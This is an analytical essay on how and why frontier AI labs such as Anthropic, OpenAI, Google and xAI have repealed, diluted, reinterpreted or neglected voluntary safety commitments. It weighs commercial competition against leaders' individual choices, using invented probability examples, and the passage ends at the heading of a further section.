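# Why frontier AI labs drop safety commitments: commercial competition, individual choices, and how to tell them apart

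## Safety commitments at frontier AI labs and the ways they are dropped

Frontier AI labs are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Since 2023 these companies have made safety commitments, which are public promises to limit the harm their models could do. They promised to test for dangerous abilities before a release, hold a model back if they could not make it safe, publish their findings, or set aside resources for safety research. Almost all of these commitments were voluntary, and the labs have since repealed some, weakened others and let a few lapse without announcing it. The neutral term "departure" covers all of these steps, including changes that a lab defends as improvements.

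### What the labs promised

The most elaborate commitments are capability-threshold policies. Anthropic issued the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have since adopted similar policies, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis on the blog of the research organization GovAI. The core of such a policy is an if-then rule. The lab describes a dangerous ability, tests its models for it, and commits in advance to certain safeguards once a model has it. If the safeguards are not ready, the lab must hold the model back until they are.

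OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies the rule to biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each area has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model is High in the biological area if it gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI may not release such a model until it has safeguards against misuse. A model is Critical if, for instance, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. The duties for a Critical model begin during development, and OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. The framework covers only harms on the scale of thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

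Other promises are simpler. Some commit resources, as OpenAI did in 2023 when it promised 20% of the computing power it had then secured to research on controlling future, much more capable AI. Some are promises to publish, such as Anthropic's commitment to release a Risk Report every three to six months. Others rule out certain uses, as Google's 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons did. These promises differ in how easily outsiders can check them. Outsiders can easily see whether a report came out on time, but few can tell how much computing power a research team received.

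### The pledges to governments

AI companies made two sets of promises to governments. In July 2023 the Biden administration obtained voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (White House, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*). Eight more joined that September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023).

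*Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023) lists the eight commitments in full. The companies promised to have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find weaknesses (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters of a trained model) from theft, and reward people who report flaws. They also promised to mark AI-generated images and audio, report on what their models can and cannot do, prioritize research on social risks, and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change. Some of these promises are too vague to break. For example, a company that promised to "work toward" information sharing can nearly always claim to be doing so. The promise to publish a report with every significant new public release is firmer, but it applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the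 market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues.

The second set, which sixteen companies accepted at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, was more demanding. Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (UK and Republic of Korea governments, 2024), each company undertook to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025, and to set thresholds beyond which the risk from a model would be intolerable. It also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not bring the risk below those thresholds. The pledge thus spread Anthropic's kind of policy across much of the industry. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic AI, MiniMax and 01.ai signed just before the French summit.

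The Seoul text also says that the companies' approaches "may evolve", provided that the companies explain the change in public. This clause covers all eight numbered paragraphs, including the promise not to deploy.

### Who can change a commitment, and who could enforce it

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of carrying out the policy) propose changes. The board of directors approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that chooses some of the directors. The Trust can therefore advise on a change but cannot veto it. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect and log the changes. The Responsible Scaling Officer also decides how to interpret the policy, which can matter as much as the power to rewrite it.

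At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards and can recommend changes to the framework. The company's leadership approves or rejects the safeguard recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) places that committee on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit behind the business. It says the group and the committee "may" review the company's determinations, so it is hard to tell how often they do.

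Investors have no formal vote in either procedure, but they have influence through directors and through the money they can withhold. People disagree about how far a board could defy them. One commenter on the forum post *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* argued that Anthropic's board has wide discretion because the company is a public benefit corporation. The commenter said the board could dismiss the chief executive and win in court even if it expected shareholders to lose heavily, as long as it had weighed their interests by a reasonable process, but doubted that the Trust would be a meaningful check in practice.

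People outside the companies had almost no means of holding them to these commitments, since neither the White House text nor the Seoul text provided for an inspector or a penalty. *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), a briefing by the law firm DWT, advised clients that binding requirements would take time and that the pledges offered "some measure of accountability" in the meantime. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compared six ways of governing AI, including medical-device regulation and the software that American courts use in sentencing. It described the labs' voluntary commitments as both the weakest institutional design of the six and the mechanism that actually governs the most capable systems. Rost acknowledges that the ratings are his own judgment, but his description of the design is hard to dispute,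 because the people who made a lab's promise can also release the lab from it.

Some safety commitments have since become law. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI places similar obligations on the companies that sign it. Brittney Gallagher summarizes these rules in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' policies. She points out that the companies still write the frameworks and check their own compliance, and that SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. A lab now risks a fine in California if it ignores its published framework, but Gallagher finds nothing in these laws to stop it from weakening the framework first.

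A lab can also keep its legal duties apart from its voluntary promises. Anthropic complies with SB 53 through a separate document, which Gallagher considers much thinner than the RSP, and the RSP remains voluntary.

### Five forms of departure

In an open repeal, a lab drops a commitment and says so publicly. Anthropic did this in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) dropped the pledge to pause development if the company could not keep risks at an acceptable level.

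Dilution is harder to notice, because the commitment stays in place but covers less. In May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote on its ASL-3 security standard, the set of protections meant to stop outsiders from stealing its more dangerous models. The standard already excluded the most sophisticated state-compromised insiders, and the amendment extended the exclusion to all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic (2026) classes this as a minor revision on its page of policy updates. In its changelog, Anthropic explains that the weapons threat the standard addresses depends on large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that the few employees able to steal one add little to that threat.

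OpenAI made a larger change when it rewrote its safety framework in April 2025. It moved a model's ability to survive, copy itself and resist shutdown from the categories with binding thresholds to a list of topics for further research, saying that its account of the threat was not yet mature. The new version also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system.

Deciding whether a new version is weaker overall takes some judgment, because some of the changes in Anthropic's changelog tighten the policy. Version 2.1 added a threshold for help to state weapons programs, and version 3.2 gave the Trust power to approve the outside reviewers of Risk Reports. Version 3.4 reduced the guaranteed readership of unredacted Risk Reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees, but it also required Anthropic to disclose when it has redacted the public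 version.

In a reinterpretation, the lab keeps the wording of a commitment but, at about the time a threshold would bind, says it requires less than readers had supposed. In February 2026, OpenAI classed its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity. Under the Preparedness Framework, that rating called for safeguards against misalignment, meaning the model pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Gallagher recounts that OpenAI conceded deep in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the standard. OpenAI then argued that the wording was "ambiguous" and that the duty arose only for models that can also act on their own over long periods. The framework gives this reading some support, since its description of the cyber risk mentions long-range autonomy. But its list of required safeguards includes protection against misalignment for large-scale internal use,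 with no such condition. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found no ambiguity, and no independent body existed to settle the matter before the release.

Missed deadlines range from the trivial to the serious. Anthropic disclosed in October 2024 that it had finished a round of tests three days late. It judged the risk minimal and responded by lengthening the interval between tests from three months to six, which slightly weakened the commitment. xAI published a complete safety framework in August 2025, six months after the date it had accepted in Seoul. The Midas Project (2025) concluded in February 2025 that most of the Seoul signatories, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had fallen short of some part of the pledge.

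The last form is silent non-performance, in which a company fails to keep a promise without amending or reinterpreting it. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four developers agreed to let the UK government test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of the four had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute pre-release access. OpenAI's 20% compute pledge is another example, if the insiders who say the team never received its share are right.

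How a lab drops a commitment determines what evidence survives. A lab that repeals a promise openly usually gives reasons, as Anthropic did in announcing *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*. The reasons may be incomplete or self-serving, but anyone can compare them with what the company said and did before. If a lab dilutes a commitment, readers can compare the old and new texts, provided the lab keeps the old one online. If it reinterprets a commitment, they can at least see that a product report does not match the policy. If it silently fails to do what it promised, it leaves almost no public evidence, and anyone who wants to explain the failure has to rely on former employees, leaked documents and testimony under oath.

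Most of the stated reasons for dropping safety commitments come from labs that document the change, because a lab that lets a commitment lapse silently gives no reason. A count of stated motives will therefore overrepresent the labs that document their decisions, and may not reflect why other labs dropped theirs.

### Broken promises and announced revisions

Labs accused of breaking their promises can point to the amendment clause, and in Anthropic's case the text supports this defense. The company calls the RSP a living document, and every version before 3.0 had an escape clause of some kind. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 clause applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version was broader and allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards whenever a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of the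 policy's thresholds without equivalent protections. They read every commitment in the old policy as conditional in principle.

Anthropic's public statements sounded firmer than that. Its 2023 announcement described a system that "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind. Many people took the pledge as binding, and Williams and Freund fault the company for not correcting them. Mowshowitz is harsher, saying in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

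When a safety policy includes an amendment clause, the company can reasonably argue that it did not violate the policy by changing it. But people who made decisions based on the policy and had no say in the change still have a legitimate complaint.

A narrow test sorts these cases better than an argument about sincerity. A lab has revised a commitment if the text allowed for change and the lab followed its own amendment procedure before the duty fell due. It has broken the commitment if it left the text unchanged and acted against it. By this test, version 3.0 of the RSP was a revision, though it came two weeks after Anthropic wrote, on February 10, 2026, that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. The new version replaced that threshold with a higher one. OpenAI had not amended the relevant passage of its framework when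 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, so the release was a breach unless OpenAI's reading of the framework is correct. The White House pledges applied until regulation arrived and had no amendment clause, so a company that ignored one before then broke it. The Seoul terms are lenient, but they require signatories to explain any change of course, so an unexplained lapse is still a breach.

The test is hard to apply to OpenAI's handling of its model Astra. On August 18, 2026, the company said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated Astra the company's first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release, with what the company called significantly strengthened protections. The 2025 framework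 required OpenAI to halt development at that level until it had specified safeguards to a Critical standard. OpenAI kept that commitment if it specified them in time, but to judge whether it did, an outsider would need to know what the standard was and when the company set it.

### Main departures by date

The entries on xAI, GPT-5.3-Codex and Google's Deep Think follow Gallagher's account.

| Date | Lab | Departure | Form |
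|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Three of four developers | Have not given the UK's institute the pre-release access agreed in November 2023 | Silent non-performance |
| May 2024 | OpenAI | Disbands the team to which it had promised 20% of its computing power in 2023 | Silent non-performance, on insiders' accounts |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Discloses a late round of tests and doubles the interval between tests | Missed deadline, then dilution |
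| February 2025 | Google | Removes its 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons | Open repeal |
| February 2025 | Most Seoul signatories | Fall short of some part of the pledge by the French summit | Missed deadline or partial non-performance |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Moves self-replication out of its binding categories and includes a competitor clause | Dilution |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Excludes more kinds of insider from its ASL-3 security standard | Dilution |
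| August 2025 | xAI | Publishes its full framework six months late | Missed deadline |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | Releases GPT-5.3-Codex on a narrow reading of its misalignment safeguards | Reinterpretation |
| February 2026 | Google | Applies an older model's evaluations to an upgraded Deep Think mode | Reinterpretation |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Drops its pledge to pause | Open repeal |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Announces a rewrite of the Preparedness Framework | Revision in progress |
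| September 2026 | OpenAI | Releases Astra, its first model at the Critical level | Unclear |

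## The two explanations and the observations that would separate them

People usually explain these departures by blaming either competition or the people in charge. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has pointed to both. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned in September that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom. In his November sequel, which Mowshowitz reviews in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he put more weight on the builders, writing that the risks of AI "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build ...".

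A chief executive can face heavy pressure and still have choices, so Amodei did not contradict himself. But the two explanations lead to different remedies. If competition forces labs to drop their promises, new leaders would drop them too, and only a rule that binds every lab would help. If the leaders have real choices, it matters a great deal who runs the labs.

### The argument from competition

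The argument starts with the cost of training a frontier model, which is more than a young company can earn in advance, so the lab has to get capital and computing power from outside. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the stock market in November 2026, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Those who supply such sums want a return. A listed company such as Microsoft would find it hard to justify spending billions on a model that the lab might withhold out of concern for the public, especially if another lab would have released it.

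Besides withholding money from a lab, funders can give their computing power to a competitor or hire away the lab's researchers. When OpenAI's directors dismissed chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, Microsoft came close to taking over most of the company's staff and computing power. Falling behind adds to the pressure on a lab because customers pay most for the best models. A lab that trails by a few months may have to sell at a loss while the leaders earn healthy margins, which leaves it with less money to catch up.

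So only labs that act as profit-maximizers stay at the frontier. Even founders who care mostly about safety need frontier models to study the dangers and attract good researchers, and they need revenue to train those models, so their safety work depends on commercial success. Their lab would keep its promises while they had little effect on its business and drop them once they held back a product that rivals were free to sell.

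Many people inside the labs accept at least part of this. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the signatories acknowledged that "intense competitive pressure" kept any lab from slowing down alone. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes a similar warning to investors in Anthropic's prospectus, that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, so the warning shows that Anthropic considered the loss possible but gives little indication of its size.

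Outside specialists also take competition seriously. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then answer again. One of the 24 risks was "competitive dynamics", meaning that developers or states race to build and deploy AI and so become more likely to release unsafe systems. It scored 3.49 out of 5 for severity, tied for the highest score with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks.

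The experts who rated this risk gave it, on average, a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if companies and governments carried on as before. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. With practical, cost-effective countermeasures, the estimate fell to 7%, one of the largest reductions in the survey. The experts may have thought competition was easier to control than other dangers, but Saeri and colleagues point out that a risk with a high starting estimate also has more room to fall.

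These results average the opinions of experts who were not asked to examine any lab's decisions, so they cannot show that competition caused any particular promise to fail. The experts rated the developers of general-purpose AI, along with governments and standards bodies, as the most responsible for dealing with nearly all the risks. Responsibility was defined partly as the ability to do something about the risks, so the experts did not treat competition as an excuse.

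The argument from competition is weakest where it moves from "the lab must satisfy its funders" to "the lab must maximize its profits". An investor who wants a stake in one of the few leading labs may tolerate a delay of some weeks. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning the company announced a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model, although index funds also had to buy the stock that day. Safe and reliable models can also be good for business. A lab's leaders have some discretion because the lab can earn less than the maximum and still stay at the frontier. The argument shows that this discretion is limited, but not that keeping a given promise would have exceeded the limit.

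### The argument from individual choice

In *An easy coordination problem?*, Katja Grace (2026), of the research group AI Impacts, doubts that the race is as hard to stop as people assume. She points out that four of the people apparently caught in it are Altman, Amodei, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. All four have said that AI poses a huge risk, and all four are powerful, rich and unusually good at getting things done. If they talked and decided to pause together, she asks, would they really be unable to win over the other people they needed, or to work out how to police the deal? The leader of China would also have to agree, and Grace wants someone to say exactly what the obstacle is there, such as that he would refuse to talk to them or that they have nothing he wants.

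Some of the practical work already exists. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses some of its research and notifies the other developers, who pause related work too. The developers then study the capability, take precautions and resume only when they meet certain conditions. Lab leaders can also talk when they want to. In September 2026, the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

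Grace's critics have several answers, one of which is the law. Nine days after those endorsements, the press reported an antitrust suit that accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. The plaintiffs claim that the agreement could harm paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026). The suit is only an accusation, but a lab's lawyers could reasonably advise against a private pact. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, add President Trump's opposition to the obstacles, though they note that the leading start-ups could in theory slow down at any time.

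Another answer is that these people have less power than they seem to. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis depend on investors, directors or a parent company for much of their power, and might lose it if they used it to stop. Musk owns more of his business but still depends on investors who expect growth.

Whether talking would be enough also depends on what the labs want. In an assurance game, each lab prefers restraint if it expects the others to do the same, so a credible conversation might be enough. In a prisoner's dilemma, each lab does better by cheating whatever the others do, so an agreement needs enforcement. Formal models of races between developers make this difference precise. Grace has not shown that a pact would hold, but leaders who say coordination is impossible should be able to say what terms they offered and who refused them.

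Critics of Anthropic go further back and accuse its founders of helping to create the race. Several founders, including Amodei, had built the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI. According to the journalist Karen Hao's book about the company, Amodei argued that OpenAI should scale up its language models as fast as possible but delay their release, so that its lead would give it time to make them safe. For GPT-3, he wanted to use all ten thousand chips in a new Microsoft supercomputer at once, when researchers considered a few dozen a lot. Some colleagues preferred a more gradual approach. Google's leaders, meanwhile, turned down a proposal to pool their computing power for one giant model, and changed their minds only after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

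If Hao is right, the future founders of Anthropic sped up when their rivals were hardly moving. Competition can explain that choice only if it includes competition from rivals who had not yet appeared. But the critics' case has gaps. Altman and other OpenAI leaders also wanted larger models, so nobody can say with much confidence how long the industry would have waited without Amodei's group. The decision to build GPT-3 quickly was also not a decision to break a promise, though it is evidence about the founders' attitude to speed and where the later pressure came from.

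Dave Karpf, who writes about the technology industry, makes a similar, more recent charge. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he largely accepts the argument from competition and says that the arc of any new technology "bends toward money". But he also thought that Anthropic was winning the race, with two profitable quarters in a row. In a companion post, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he remarks that Amodei was very concerned about the dangers, but not enough to delay the stock-market listing. In Karpf's view, Amodei was free to delay it and chose not to. A defender of Anthropic would reply that the listing brought in the capital it needed to stay in the race. It is hard to say who is right without knowing how much cash the company had.

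The general case against blaming "the incentives" comes from outside the AI industry. In *No, it's not The Incentives—it's you*, the psychologist Tal Yarkoni (2018) criticizes scientists who cut corners and say that the career system left them no choice. He agrees that bad incentives exist but gives nine reasons for not using them as an excuse. He begins with Diederik Stapel, who fabricated the data in more than 50 publications and put much of the blame on the pressure to publish. Stapel's colleagues rejected his excuse because they faced the same pressure and did not make up data. Yarkoni thinks they should be just as hard on their own smaller offences.

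Yarkoni also observes that people who blame the incentives rarely have data. They assume that honest work would ruin them, when cutting corners might only raise a young researcher's chance of a permanent post from 7% to 11% (his illustrative figures). Likewise, an AI lab that says it could not afford to keep a promise could publish an estimate of what keeping it would have cost. Yarkoni also doubts that researchers who plan to behave well once they have a secure job will do so, because each promotion brings new reasons to wait. The same doubt applies to the plan that Hao attributes to Amodei, which is to get ahead first and use the lead for safety.

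Most of Yarkoni's essay is about blame, and people can be to blame for something that incentives also caused. He compares scientists to speeding drivers, who have a reason to hurry but still have to pay the fine. One reader objected that appeals to conscience may work on an individual but will not change a whole profession, which needs different incentives. That may well be true, but individuals can still be to blame for what they do.

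Incentives can also be personal. Ethics Unwrapped, an educational project at the University of Texas, argues that incentives in AI overwhelm moral constraints, but some of its examples have little to do with a company's survival. One senior employee of an AI start-up thought there was a 50% chance that AI would end life as we know it. Asked how he could go on building it, he said that in the meantime he got to have a nice house and car. A leader who drops a promise for wealth or a place in history is also responding to an incentive, but such cases belong under individual choice because the lab might have kept its position without dropping the promise.

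### Selection and changes of belief

Another of Yarkoni's readers suggested that scientists should keep Darwin in mind. Bad incentives may favor people who were already more willing to compromise, without corrupting anyone. In the AI industry, investors can back the most ambitious founders, boards can replace a hesitant chief executive, and worried researchers can resign. A cautious lab can also fall so far behind that people no longer count it as a frontier lab.

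Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists the race for market share and founders' overconfidence as separate problems in the frontier AI industry, but they may be connected. One of the biases he finds there is the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder in an auction tends to be the person who most overestimates the prize. If the AI industry goes to whoever bets the most on it, people who underrate its dangers will tend to end up in charge.

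Both explanations are partly right if competition selects the leaders whose character then determines what happens to a promise. Which explanation fits better depends on the time span. A more cautious chief executive might save a promise this year, but if the board dismisses her or the lab loses its place at the frontier, the industry will look much the same a few years later.

Leaders also change their minds. They may decide that a model is less dangerous than they feared, that the rule they wrote tests for the wrong thing, or that holding back a model achieves nothing because another lab will release one just like it. This last argument is the replacement excuse, though leaders may sincerely believe it. A change of mind can also go against a lab's commercial interests. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that over the previous few months he had become convinced that labs must improve their models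 more slowly.

Sincerity is hard to check from outside because people are quick to believe what suits them. The forum post *AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)* complains that lab leaders keep insisting that coordination could never happen, which it calls "an awfully convenient belief". A leader could hold that belief sincerely and still hold it because of the money. In that case, competitive pressure acted by changing the leader's belief, so it makes little sense to count the pressure and the change of belief as rival causes.

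Some leaders may never have wanted restraint. They may think the benefits of AI justify the risks, in which case they would move almost as fast without rivals. Their lobbying is some evidence of what they want, because a leader who wants to slow down but cannot risk going first would be expected to ask governments to slow everyone. Skeptics used to point out that the labs were not doing this.

A July 2026 petition asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, and Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei, several of Anthropic's other founders and OpenAI's chief scientist had signed it. In November, Amodei asked Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train new ones, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. The petition committed its signatories to very little, since it asked for tools to use if a slowdown became necessary.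 The waiting period would bind Anthropic as well as its rivals, so Amodei's proposal is better evidence that he wants shared restraint. That evidence is still imperfect, because a leading company can also gain from a rule that makes it harder for others to catch up.

### Two counterfactuals and an invented example

Testing either explanation requires specifying what would have happened under different conditions. Competition explains why a lab dropped a promise if the same leader, with the same beliefs, would have kept it under less pressure, for example because a law required every rival to do the same. Individual choice explains it if another leader under the same pressure would have kept the promise and the lab would have stayed at the frontier. The last condition is necessary because a leader who can keep a promise only by ruining the lab's position has no meaningful choice.

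"Another leader" has to mean someone who could realistically have got the job. If investors and directors would never have accepted a person who would keep the promise, the explanation is the selection of leaders. A change of belief explains why the promise was dropped if the same leader, under the same pressure, would have kept it had their belief not changed.

More than one of these claims can be true of the same dropped pledge. Suppose a lab's chance of dropping a pledge depends only on how cautious its leader is and how much pressure it faces. The percentages in this example are invented.

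| | Low pressure | High pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious leader | 10% | 40% |
| Incautious leader | 30% | 90% |

A lab with an incautious leader under high pressure is 80 percentage points more likely to drop the pledge than a lab with a cautious leader under low pressure. How much of this difference is attributed to competition depends on whether the pressure or the leader is changed first. If the pressure is raised first, the chance goes from 10% to 40%, so pressure accounts for 30 points and the change of leader for the other 50. If the leader is changed first, the chance goes from 10% to 30%, and raising the pressure then takes it to 90%, so pressure accounts for 60 points.

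Both calculations are correct, so the share due to competition has no single value. Pressure alone adds 30 points and an incautious leader alone adds 20. The remaining 30 appear only when both are present, and no fact determines which of the two they belong to. Averaging the two calculations would attribute 45 points to pressure, but that is only a convention.

Questions about one change at a time are easier to answer. Imagine 100 labs with incautious leaders under high pressure, of which 90 drop the pledge. Assume that neither higher pressure nor an incautious leader ever causes a lab to keep a pledge it would otherwise drop. If pressure had been low, 30 of the 90 would still have dropped it, so lower pressure would have prevented 60 of the 90 drops, or two-thirds. If the leaders had been cautious, 40 of the 90 would still have dropped it, so cautious leaders would have prevented 50, or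 56%. The two shares add up to more than 100% because either change alone would have saved the pledge in at least 20 of the labs.

To add selection to the same example, suppose that 40% of leaders are incautious when pressure is low and 80% when it is high, because investors and boards prefer incautious leaders when competition is fierce. Labs then drop the pledge 18% of the time under low pressure and 80% under high pressure. If the mix of leaders had stayed the same, the second figure would have been 60%, so 20 points of the 62-point difference come from competition's effect on who leads the labs. Someone who studied only the leaders' personalities could easily attribute those 20 points to character.

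### Four comparisons

Researchers can compare cases that differ in one respect, since they can't observe what the same lab would have done under a different chief executive. The table shows the pattern that each explanation predicts if it is the main one.

| Comparison | Competition | Individual choice | Selection | Change of belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different leaders, same market | Similar conduct | Different conduct | Similar conduct, because the leaders are alike | Conduct varies with each leader's beliefs |
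| Same leader, different pressure | More departures as pressure rises | Little change | Little change until a new leader arrives | Departures follow new evidence or arguments |
| Cheap and costly promises at one lab | The lab drops the costly ones | Depends on the leader's aims; a careless leader neglects both | Depends on the type of leader the market favors | The lab drops those its leader considers useless |
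| Order of events | A rival moves first | No fixed order | No fixed order | The change of mind comes first |

**One test is to compare different leaders in the same market.** Yarkoni's argument about Stapel makes this kind of comparison, since other psychologists worked under the same incentives and behaved differently. AI labs are harder to match. Google can pay for its models out of its advertising business, while Anthropic and OpenAI have had to raise money from investors, so a difference in conduct may reflect a difference in funding. Founders also shape their companies from the start, and staff and customers may then reinforce that direction. Following one lab through a change of leader avoids some of these problems, but boards often replace a leader because the company's circumstances have changed.

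Similar conduct is also hard to interpret. If only one type of leader can survive in the market, researchers who compare the surviving leaders will find no effect of leadership, even if the effect would be large among a wider range of people. And since every frontier lab now faces strong competition, researchers can't compare leaders under weak competition. In the invented example, they would find a gap of 50 points but could not know that it shrinks to 20 when competition is weaker.

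One test is to compare how the same leader acts under different levels of commercial pressure, but other things change along with the pressure. As models become more capable, if-then promises that once required nothing start to apply, and the same models bring in more revenue. A leader might therefore drop a promise in 2026 that required nothing in 2023, even if no rival existed. Leaders also add to the pressure they complain about. Quartz made this point about an earlier essay in which Amodei called the trillions of dollars at stake a "trap" while helping to lead the race for that money.

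A sudden outside shock gives a cleaner test. In late January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, which panicked American technology companies and investors. Google removed its weapons pledge in February, and OpenAI added a competitor clause to its framework in April. This timing fits the competition explanation. But the Trump administration had also just taken office and rescinded President Biden's executive order on safe AI, as Ethics Unwrapped recounts, so weakening a promise probably became less politically risky around the same time. It is also not obvious why a cheap Chinese model would make Google want to build AI for weapons.

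One way to separate the two explanations is to compare promises that would put a lab at a disadvantage to its rivals with promises that wouldn't. Both kinds can come from the same lab, with the same leader and in the same market. A promise that takes a lot of work may still not disadvantage a lab if every other lab keeps it too. OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power was a disadvantage, because the company could have used the chips for products. Writing a safety framework was a small task for xAI, which had the resources to train frontier models, so competition is a poor explanation for why the framework arrived six months late. Even if the staff were too busy competing to write it sooner, someone had decided to put their other work first.

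If a lab breaks only the promises that would hurt it commercially, its motive is harder to interpret, because a leader who wants to get rich will drop the same promises as one who wants the lab to survive. A leader who has sincerely come to doubt the value of pausing can also produce this pattern, if pausing is the promise that would hurt the lab most. Outsiders seldom know how much keeping a promise really sets a lab back. Amodei called his company's six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original starting date, so only the company could say how much time it had given up.

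**The order of events is evidence, but it can mislead.** If a lab drops a promise before any rival has done anything to threaten it, competition seems a weaker explanation, though it could still be the right one because labs hear about one another's plans and may act before a launch they expect. Even when the rival moves first, both labs may be reacting to the same technical advance. The order is also harder to interpret when a lab's policy has a competitor clause, which allows it to lower its safeguards only after a rival acts. A lab that already wants to lower them then has a reason to wait for the rival.

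### How much a rival's earlier move proves

The typical evidence for the competition explanation is a costly promise that a lab dropped after a rival acted. A short calculation shows that such a case should shift opinion only a little. It compares two hypotheses: the lab would have kept the promise under less pressure, or it would have dropped it anyway. The strength of the evidence is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. The figures below are again invented.

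Suppose that 90% of the promises dropped because of pressure were burdensome to keep, compared with 70% of those that leaders would have dropped anyway. The second figure is also high because leaders have little reason to drop a promise that places no burden on them. Suppose also that a rival had made a notable release in the 60 days before the promise was dropped in 95% of the cases where pressure was decisive, and in 85% of the other cases. These figures are close because releases are frequent. If rivals make one notable release a month on average, at random dates, the chance of at least one in any given 60 days is 1 − e⁻², or about 86%.

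If cost and timing are independent under each hypothesis, the likelihood ratio is

(0.90 × 0.95) ÷ (0.70 × 0.85) ≈ 1.44.

For someone who began with even odds, this evidence raises the probability that commercial pressure was decisive to only 59%, because the explanation based on individual choices predicts the same evidence almost as well.

With the same figures, the opposite observations are more informative. If the lab dropped a promise that was cheap to keep, the ratio is 0.10 ÷ 0.30, or one-third, and the probability falls from 50% to 25%. If no rival had moved in the previous 60 days, the ratio is 0.05 ÷ 0.15, also one-third. Both observations together would lower the probability to 10%.

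Evidence for competition has to be something that would rarely turn up if competitive pressure had not been decisive. An example is an internal memo, written before the decision, in which the lab's leaders say they would keep the promise if a particular rival had not launched its model. Suppose that such a memo comes to light in 30% of the cases where pressure was decisive and in 5% of the others. Because the memo is six times as likely in the first group, finding one raises the probability that pressure was decisive from 50% to 86%. The 5% figure assumes that the leaders did not expect a court or a journalist to read the memo one day. If they did, they might have written it whatever their reasons were.

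## Game-theoretic models of competing developers

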